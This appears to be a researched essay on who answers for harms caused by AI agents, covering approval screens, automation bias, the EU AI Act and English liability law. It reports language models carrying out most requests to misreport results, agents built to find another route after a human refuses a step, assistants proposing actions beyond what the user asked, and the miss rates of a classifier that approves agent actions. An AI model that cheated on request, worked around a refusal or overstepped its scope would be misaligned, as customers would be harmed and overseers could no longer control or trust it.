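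- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design, development and use understands the system's abilities and limits. She also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires a person to predict or approve every act, so this reply is an objection to Matthias's conception of control, and also to his premise that control is lost when supervision is impossible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that an unsupervised self-driving car could meet the conditions if it ran in its own lane with signs it could read. Systems that reprogram themselves might not meet them.

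In the invented example, the agent applied the legal time limit for returns instead of the retailer's longer one. Tracking failed because the retailer's promise to its customers had no effect on the decision. Tracing would also fail if the manager who let the agent work alone knew that its checker caught 90% of errors in tests, but didn't know that the checker tended to make this same mistake. Both problems can be fixed in fairly ordinary ways.

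The conditions are less helpful when people disagree about whose reasons count. A customer wants her money and the retailer wants to limit fraud, but the term "relevant reasons" doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A company might also meet the tracing condition only formally, by sending a manager on a course and naming her as the responsible person.

Better models probably make tracking easier, because they are better at working out what people mean. But they may make tracing harder, because the manager has to keep up with a system whose limits change with each release. If the system rarely fails, she also gets little practice at noticing how it fails.

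### People who set vague goals

All of this has mostly assumed an operator who wants the agent to behave well. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could profit if the agent misreported. In the first of their four main studies, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the number reported for each roll. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program do it, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

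| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person, with no program | 95% |
| The program, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| The program, with a choice of training data | About 50% |
| The program, with a goal set on the dial | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their results were very similar.

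Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it carelessly would usually count as a cheat. The 15% figure may therefore exaggerate how many people meant to be dishonest. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls directly.

Their explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. In this task misreporting was the only way to earn more, so someone who chose "maximize profit" had little excuse for not knowing what would happen. This makes it harder for operators to rely on a responsibility gap, because some ignorance about what an agent will do is convenient, and the person who benefits from it may have helped to create it. The invented retailer would be in a similar position if it told its agent only to "cut refund costs by 15%" and the agent began refusing valid claims. The retailer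 would have a better excuse than the dice players, since there are honest ways to cut refund costs. Whether the law would treat it as intending the refusals is a separate question.

The effect was much weaker when people gave instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct agents today. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. Some people only hinted that they wanted cheating. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

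The bigger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Newer models have since replaced the four tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the rates may be quite different now. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. Three of the four models still mostly cheated in the die-roll task when they received only a general reminder about honesty.

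A clerk who handles refunds can refuse to cheat a customer. If the retailer replaces her with an AI agent, it may lose that check without noticing.

Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people delegating to other humans tended to pick those who would give the least away. So at least some of the temptation to behave worse comes from delegation itself.

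### Could the agent itself be responsible?

If no person can fairly answer for a harm, perhaps the agent could. Facal's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026) notes that AI researchers often use the word "agent" without implying moral responsibility, so the label doesn't show that a system can be responsible. Floridi thinks today's systems can act effectively without any understanding or intention, according to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. If he is right, they don't meet the usual conditions for blame.

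*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as it finds useful. This approach is meant to avoid the question of what an AI system really is. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI system could likewise be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

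Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody left to sue. Maritime law handles a similar problem by letting claimants sue a ship, which a court can seize and sell if the owner doesn't appear. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

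This is a reasonable proposal for agents without owners, but most agents that businesses use today have an identifiable operator. A ship is also worth a lot of money and can't be in two places at once, whereas someone could copy an agent's software before a court seized it. The agent would also need a source of funds. If its operator provided them, personhood would work much like an insurance policy, and victims could go uncompensated if the operator provided too little.

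Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry instead that schemes like the form of electronic personhood the European Parliament proposed in 2017 could draw attention away from the people who ought to be preventing harm. Sparrow's point about punishment also still applies, because taking an agent's money compensates the victim but doesn't make the agent regret anything.

More capable agents might weaken some of these objections. An agent that could understand a complaint, recognise that it had acted wrongly and reliably change its conduct would be a better candidate for responsibility than current agents. But an agent could do all of that convincingly without caring about the outcome, and it isn't clear what test would show whether it cared. Even if an agent passed such a test, the retailer would still have decided to put it in charge of refunds.

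## When a human approval carries responsibility

At the invented retailer, the clerk looks at 400 of the agent's 20,000 daily actions and clicks "approve" on each one, so the retailer can point out that a person decided them. If one of those payments goes to the wrong customer, the clerk is the obvious person to blame, because she could have stopped it and her name is in the log.

Clicking "approve" is weak evidence that someone made a decision. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame include that the person could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. To meet these conditions, someone approving an agent's actions needs adequate information, competence and time, as well as real power to refuse.

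### What a valid approval requires

| Condition | What the clerk needs | What defeats it | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | The order, the customer's message, the policy that applies and the exact payment | A summary that leaves out the photo or uses the wrong returns period | Supplier |
| Competence | Knowledge of refund rules and of how the agent tends to fail | Training that covers only which buttons to press | Operator |
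| Time | Enough to check the facts that matter | A queue longer than her shift | Operator |
| Real power to refuse | A refusal that stops the payment and doesn't count against her | A target for clearing the queue, or an agent that tries again another way | Operator and supplier |

The clerk controls almost none of these conditions. If one isn't met, whoever could have met it bears most of the blame for what she missed. She still bears some of it. Even with only thirty seconds per case, she should notice a £6,000 refund for a £60 coat. And if she knows that she is approving cases unread, she should probably tell someone.

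Because every approval screen has a "deny" button, it is easy to overlook whether the approver can actually prevent an outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. If the agent can still reach the same outcome after she blocks one step, the approver has less power than she thinks.

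Even when the clerk is well informed, her approval covers only the action she is asked to approve. When she approves a £60 refund, she is not also approving the decision to let the agent handle 20,000 actions a day, or the choice of a checker that misses the same errors as the main model. The retailer still has a duty to explain the mistake to the customer and put it right.

### The moral crumple zone

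*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, and the person operating it takes the blame.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so the aircraft handed control to the pilots, who now had to fly without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, but the way to recover from a stall is to push it down.

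The design of the cockpit made this mistake harder to correct. The other pilot tried to take over, but neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. Once the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

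French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes on this type of aircraft, but had not yet replaced them on this one. Elish also points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so under that standard only the pilot can have failed if the handover then goes wrong.

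The pilots made the fatal error, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But she objects that the attention on them hid everyone else's part in it. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, and skills fade when automation takes over. A refund clerk could lose her skills in the same way if the agent handled all the ordinary cases and sent her only the unusual ones.

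Moral crumple zones don't appear after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the press reported it, investigators had spent months on inquiries and found the manufacturer at fault, so the technicians did not take the blame. A record of exactly what the clerk saw when she approved a payment might protect her in the same way.

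Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the American press coverage of them, which can't show how common the pattern is. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their five studies, people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, the car had a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death or had caused it, on 100-point scales.

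When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. People also blamed a machine main driver less for the same actions when its backup was a human who could have intervened. In the first study, with 786 participants, the machine's blame score was 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with another machine as backup.

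The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 in a study that used realistic news articles, and only 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The tendency is probably real, but it may be small among the general public. Awad and colleagues still worry that juries will be too lenient with car manufacturers, and they saw the same pattern in how the press treated the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. Later research, summarised in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), suggests that people hold drivers less responsible as automation increases, but still partly responsible.

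A wrongly approved refund has the same structure as these crashes, because the agent proposes a bad payment and the clerk fails to stop it. Nobody has shown that customers or managers would judge it the same way.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says in a statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes the statement as attributing the advice to "an agent".

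Amazon calls this a user error and says the cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which the engineer's mistake was to believe the tool. Amazon doesn't blame only the engineer, since it also says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have had. But it doesn't say whether the engineer could have known that the wiki was outdated, so it's hard to say how much blame the engineer deserves.

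Press accounts of Amazon's internal documents describe a larger role for AI. An early version of a meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that the executive in charge wanted "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

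The engineer was acting on advice, not approving an agent's planned action. But an approver who relies on an agent's summary is in much the same position, because either may have no easy way to tell that the source was wrong.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many things that they stop paying attention. A rested, conscientious clerk can still have automation bias, so giving her fewer things to approve may not be enough.

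The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the invented retailer lets the clerk approve with one click but makes her write a reason for every refusal, it pushes her towards approval.

Automation bias is not universal, though. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies but not in four others, all of which had used experts on tasks that suited their field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An experienced clerk with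 time to think may therefore do better than most experimental participants.

Several recent experiments have tested people supervising AI agents, with discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

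The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Some of these were arguably harmless, such as phoning the airport, which most people allowed. Excluding that call, they still allowed about a third. People took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. A session that short is unlikely to cause much fatigue, so Yan's results mainly show how people judge requests before they get tired.

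Another group of 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope requests they saw. This rate isn't entirely comparable with the other groups' rates, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the request, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group. But the group also blocked fewer out-of-scope actions overall. People in every group reported feeling in control, so an approver's confidence is not good evidence that her approvals are sound.

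Better information does seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's original instructions. Each person used one of four approval screens:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
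|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People using the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests. That was fewer than half as many as with the simplest screen, but they took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the extra benefit of organising them is uncertain. The analysis was exploratory, and each screen had only 20 users.

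In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but their checks could not have exposed the hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They were making an effort, so their problem was closer to a lack of competence than a lack of attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they need to supervise it while it works.

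Most research of this kind relies on artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. People may be more careful with their own bank account than with an invented one, or less careful after six months of prompts. There is a little evidence from real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. (Some reports fell into both categories.)

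### Four hundred requests a day

If the invented retailer's clerk spends 30 seconds on each of her 400 requests, she needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she spends 5 minutes on each, long enough to read the customer's message, look at the photo and check the order against the returns policy, she needs over 33 hours. At that pace, the retailer would need about five clerks, each reviewing for seven hours a day.

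The upgrade doubled her queue, so she now has about one minute per request instead of two. The requests are probably harder too, since the loop is supposed to handle the easy ones and send her the rest.

Suppose the loop's selection works, and both of the day's expected serious errors are among the 400 requests she receives. She could approve everything unread and still be right 398 times, which is 99.5% accuracy. A manager who looked only at that figure would think she was doing an excellent job. To judge whether her approvals are useful, the retailer would need to know how many of the bad requests she stops.

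If she misses an error that would have taken five minutes to find, most of the blame belongs to the manager who gave her one minute. The manager can fairly reply that she could have taken longer only if she was free to leave 300 requests waiting until the next day, with customers complaining about the delay.

The retailer could shorten the clerk's queue by sending her fewer requests. She would have time to decide each one properly, but no person would decide the rest. Some of the responsibility would shift from the clerk's reviews to the retailer's choice of which requests she sees.

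### When a model does the approving

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual permission prompts. It built auto mode, which leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, partly because users had stopped reading the prompts closely. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since perhaps 93% of the requests deserve approval.

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast and errs on the side of blocking, and the second is slower and rechecks whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead to a bad decision. The refund clerk doesn't have this protection if she relies on the agent's account of each case.

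Anthropic measured two kinds of error, blocking harmless actions and letting dangerous ones through:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

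The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The classifier may be a better approver than some people, but comparing this figure with the 40.3% that people allowed in Yan's experiment can't settle the question, because the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is a clear improvement on skipping permission checks altogether, and arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

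The second stage spares users many interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic made that trade-off when it designed the product, before any particular action came up for approval. A supplier that makes such a choice should be responsible for whether it was reasonable and for telling operators about the remaining errors.

The operator is responsible for choosing to use the classifier on a particular job. An operator that reads about the classifier's 17% miss rate and then gives the agent access to the only copy of a customer database can't avoid blame for a deletion by saying that the software approved it. If the classifier was on by default and the operator never checked the setting, the supplier deserves a larger share of the blame, although an operator should find out what its agent can do unsupervised.

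No one should treat the user as having approved each action the classifier lets through. She approved the arrangement at most, and whether that approval was valid depends on what she knew about it. Likewise, no person approved the invented retailer's 19,600 other actions a day, though the log may record that the checking model "approved" them. Telling a customer that someone had reviewed her case would be misleading.

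### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. The oversight must also suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

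Article 26 requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Operators must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The invented refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the two articles are a useful standard for judging its clerk's approvals.

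Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act match the conditions for a valid approval fairly well. Article 14 covers information and the ability to override the system, and Article 26 covers competence and authority. Neither mentions the time a reviewer needs for each case. A regulator could treat time as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but a company could also appoint a trained and authorised person, give her 400 cases a day, and argue that it had complied.

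Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to oversight requirements more generally. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability. In an earlier experiment, he and Yiling Chen gave people an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants awaiting trial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in some conditions the scores widened the racial disparity in the participants' decisions.

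Before a government body adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the body proposes. The public should then have a chance to review that case.

The evidence from agents mostly supports Green's first criticism, although the better approval screens suggest that people's performance can improve. His second criticism is harder to apply to the Act, which requires accuracy, risk management and record-keeping as well as oversight. If a system must allow people to oversee it "effectively", a regulator could reasonably ask a company to prove that people do so. But neither article sets how many errors an overseer has to catch, and telling overseers about automation bias doesn't show that they have overcome it.

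## How the law ties an agent's acts to the business that runs it

The EU's oversight rules govern how companies supervise an AI system but don't settle who compensates a customer. If the invented retailer's agent wrongly refuses sixty refunds, those customers can't claim against the agent, because the law treats only human beings and bodies such as companies as legal persons. An agent can't make a contract in its own name. It also can't own money, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court could give one. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, responsibility therefore has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use the system.

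The operator is the obvious defendant for a customer, because she knows who it is and usually has a contract with it. The law can connect an operator to its agent's act in several ways, some of which require proof that the operator was careless. That requirement matters more as agents improve, because a retailer that bought a good agent and tested it properly may not have been careless.

### A chatbot's promise about a refund

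The best-known case involves a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly across Canada after his grandmother's death, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

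In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

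Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada said the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

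Rivers only briefly explained why he found Air Canada careless. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and he inferred a lack of reasonable care largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A better-prepared company could produce test results and argue that such errors were rare. But Rivers also wrote that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, which suggests that good test results might not have helped. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, so they can decide for themselves whether such evidence is a defence.

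Air Canada's chatbot could only give advice. A refund agent that made the same mistake could have paid Moffatt immediately, and the airline would have been the one trying to reverse the payment.

### The UK Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. The Taskforce is backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. A team of barristers drafted the statement, and the Taskforce consulted the public before publishing it. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement covers unintended harm. It leaves out data protection, public authorities' use of AI, and how AI forms contracts. Whittaker was in the statement's expert group, so his praise for it isn't independent.

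The Taskforce's statement isn't binding, and few AI cases have reached the English courts, but it may still influence judges. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". It associates autonomy with an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, reasoning that people can't inspect, and limited user control over the results. This use of "autonomous" is broad, and seems to include a model that only suggests replies to a clerk who makes every decision.

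The statement's main conclusions on who is likely to be liable are:

| Party | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Operator or other user | Liable for foreseeable harm if it uses AI carelessly |
| Professional, such as a doctor or lawyer | Liable for falling below the standard of a competent colleague, which can include failing to use AI |
| Supplier of a narrow application | May be liable if it should have known that the product made harmful errors that users would struggle to detect |
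| Developer of a general-purpose model | Usually not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses |

According to the statement, professionals will probably be negligent if they don't investigate a new AI system before using it, don't oversee its outputs, or put a client's confidential information into an insecure system. They may also have to tell the client that they are using AI. These duties concern the professional's own work, so a better model doesn't remove them, though it could reduce how much checking a competent professional would do.

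When an AI acts autonomously and causes harm, the Taskforce finds it "highly likely" that a developer or operator would be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Pinsent Masons infers that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. This goes somewhat further than the quoted passage, in which the Taskforce says that much depends on the system's capabilities, limitations and autonomy, and on how closely anyone supervised it. But according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

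### Contract, negligence and the missing employee

Contract and consumer law give the hypothetical retailer's customers the simplest routes to a remedy. If a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent refuses it, the retailer has failed to pay what it owes. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the retailer can't avoid paying by showing that it bought an excellent agent. A more sophisticated agent may refuse fewer valid claims, but the retailer still owes the full refund on each one the agent refuses.

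A stranger is in a weaker position, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Suppose the invented agent suspects fraud and wrongly reports a card as stolen. The card belongs to a woman who has never shopped with the retailer, and her bank blocks it while she is abroad. She would probably have to rely on negligence, and she might struggle to show that the retailer owed her a duty of care, because English courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. IMDA's working group in Singapore was similarly concerned about making companies owe a duty to the world at large.

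She would also have to find a human failing, such as the retailer giving the agent too much power, testing it badly or ignoring earlier complaints. The agent's mistake wouldn't by itself prove any of these.

If a clerk had carelessly made the same report, the stranger could have claimed against the retailer under vicarious liability, even if the retailer had trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. The Taskforce says vicarious liability doesn't apply to an AI's own acts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer is vicariously liable only for the wrong of another legal person, and an AI isn't one. The retailer would still be vicariously liable if an employee used the agent carelessly, but the upgraded agent carries out 19,600 actions a day that no employee reviews.

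The stranger could have a claim if a clerk made the mistake but none if an agent made the same one. A business shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software that makes the same errors. This is a good reason to change or extend the law, but it doesn't show that English courts would do so. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

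Courts that did so would have to decide what counts as a wrong when the agent itself owes no duties. They could ask whether an employee who did the same thing would have been negligent. That would leave victims in the same position as when employees did the work, but it might become too lenient where agents are much more reliable than people, because it could excuse human mistakes that a decent agent should never make.

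Some operators already can't avoid liability by arguing that an agent did the work instead of a clerk. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A court might not find that a retailer owes a similar duty to a stranger whose card its agent reports.

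Claimants also have to prove what went wrong, and some members of IMDA's working group thought this could be nearly impossible with a trained model. Even when the code is correct, the fault may lie in the amount or quality of the training data. Other members replied that courts have dealt with difficult technical evidence before. Normally a claimant must also show that she wouldn't have suffered the harm without the defendant's breach.

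The Taskforce thinks English courts could help a claimant by drawing inferences against a company that failed to keep records, or by considering simulations of what the AI would have done with different safeguards. Mishcon de Reya adds that where several breaches of duty combined to cause one harm, the claimant may only need to show that the defendant's breach materially contributed to it.

An agent's log could make some facts easier to prove. The invented retailer can retrieve every payment request the agent made, whereas a clerk who handled 400 cases in a day is unlikely to remember a particular one. The log won't necessarily show why the model made the request. In Moffatt's case, the missing evidence hurt the airline, because Rivers assumed that any figures it held on the bereavement fare wouldn't have helped it.

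### Whose knowledge counts

In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. Software isn't a legal person, so it doesn't fit this definition. IMDA's group briefly considered whether courts could apply agency rules anyway, on the basis that the operator had authorised the software's acts, then turned to contract and negligence.

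When an AI agent follows its instructions, a court can look to the intention of the business that runs it. If a retailer tells its agent to refuse returns after 60 days, and the agent does so, the refusal is the retailer's decision. It's harder to know whose intention matters when the agent departs from its instructions.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside prices. Another company, B2C2, had a trading program that then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. To justify undoing the trades, Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a rule that can release one side from a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake.

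Two programs had made the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when he wrote it. He didn't know of any mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a serious error.

The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority's approach suits such software because the programmer had in effect decided in advance how it would respond. With a language model, there may be no such decision to examine. IMDA's paper therefore treats it as an open question whether the approach extends to AI agents, and notes a risk that companies could disclaim liability because their agent did something unexpected.

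Suppose a customer of the invented retailer has her own shopping agent. Overnight, the retailer's agent offers a £600 settlement for a £60 coat, and the shopping agent accepts. Under the majority's approach, the retailer is probably bound, because whoever built the shopping agent knew nothing about this offer. Under the minority's approach, the retailer could probably withdraw, because any reasonable person would see that the offer was a mistake.

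The minority's test seems better suited to agents because it doesn't depend on finding someone who thought about the transaction in advance. But businesses would be less certain which contracts they could rely on. The test is easy to apply to a £600 offer for a £60 coat, but much harder to apply to a £75 offer for the same coat.

Deceit requires that a person knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended someone to act on it. The Taskforce says this doesn't require anyone to have reviewed each statement, as long as people were sufficiently involved in setting the AI's objectives or deploying it.

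If the retailer tells its agent only to "cut refund costs by 15%", the instruction alone doesn't prove dishonesty. But if managers learn that the agent is telling customers they have no legal rights, and leave it running because the savings look good, they would struggle to deny that they were at least reckless. A more capable agent could increase this risk, because it might find a dishonest way to meet the target without anyone suggesting it.

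### California removes one defence

California has barred an argument much like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under its Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. It doesn't create a new kind of liability, so a claimant still has to prove her case. If the invented retailer sold to customers in California, it couldn't defend a claim there by saying its agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that its supplier had concealed a fault, or that a reasonable retailer wouldn't have anticipated the harm.

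The last of these comes close to the argument, now barred, that the agent did it by itself. The retailer can probably still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do that, if the claim depends on foreseeability. Much of the dispute would then be about what exactly the retailer had to foresee.

### Foreseeing a harm without foreseeing how it happens

IMDA's paper distinguishes the risk of harm, the type of harm and how it happens. To establish a duty of care, the claimant needs to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen some risk of harm to her. To recover damages, she needs to show that the type of harm was foreseeable. She generally doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen how the harm would happen.

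The classic authority on the manner of harm is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords. Post Office workers left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and badly burned him. The workers could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, which was enough for liability even though they couldn't have predicted an explosion.

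One view in the working group was that unpredictable agents don't cause the law much trouble, because their strange behaviour is often like the explosion. A company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts. But it would foresee that the agent could cause financial loss, perhaps by trading badly, and theft causes the same type of harm.

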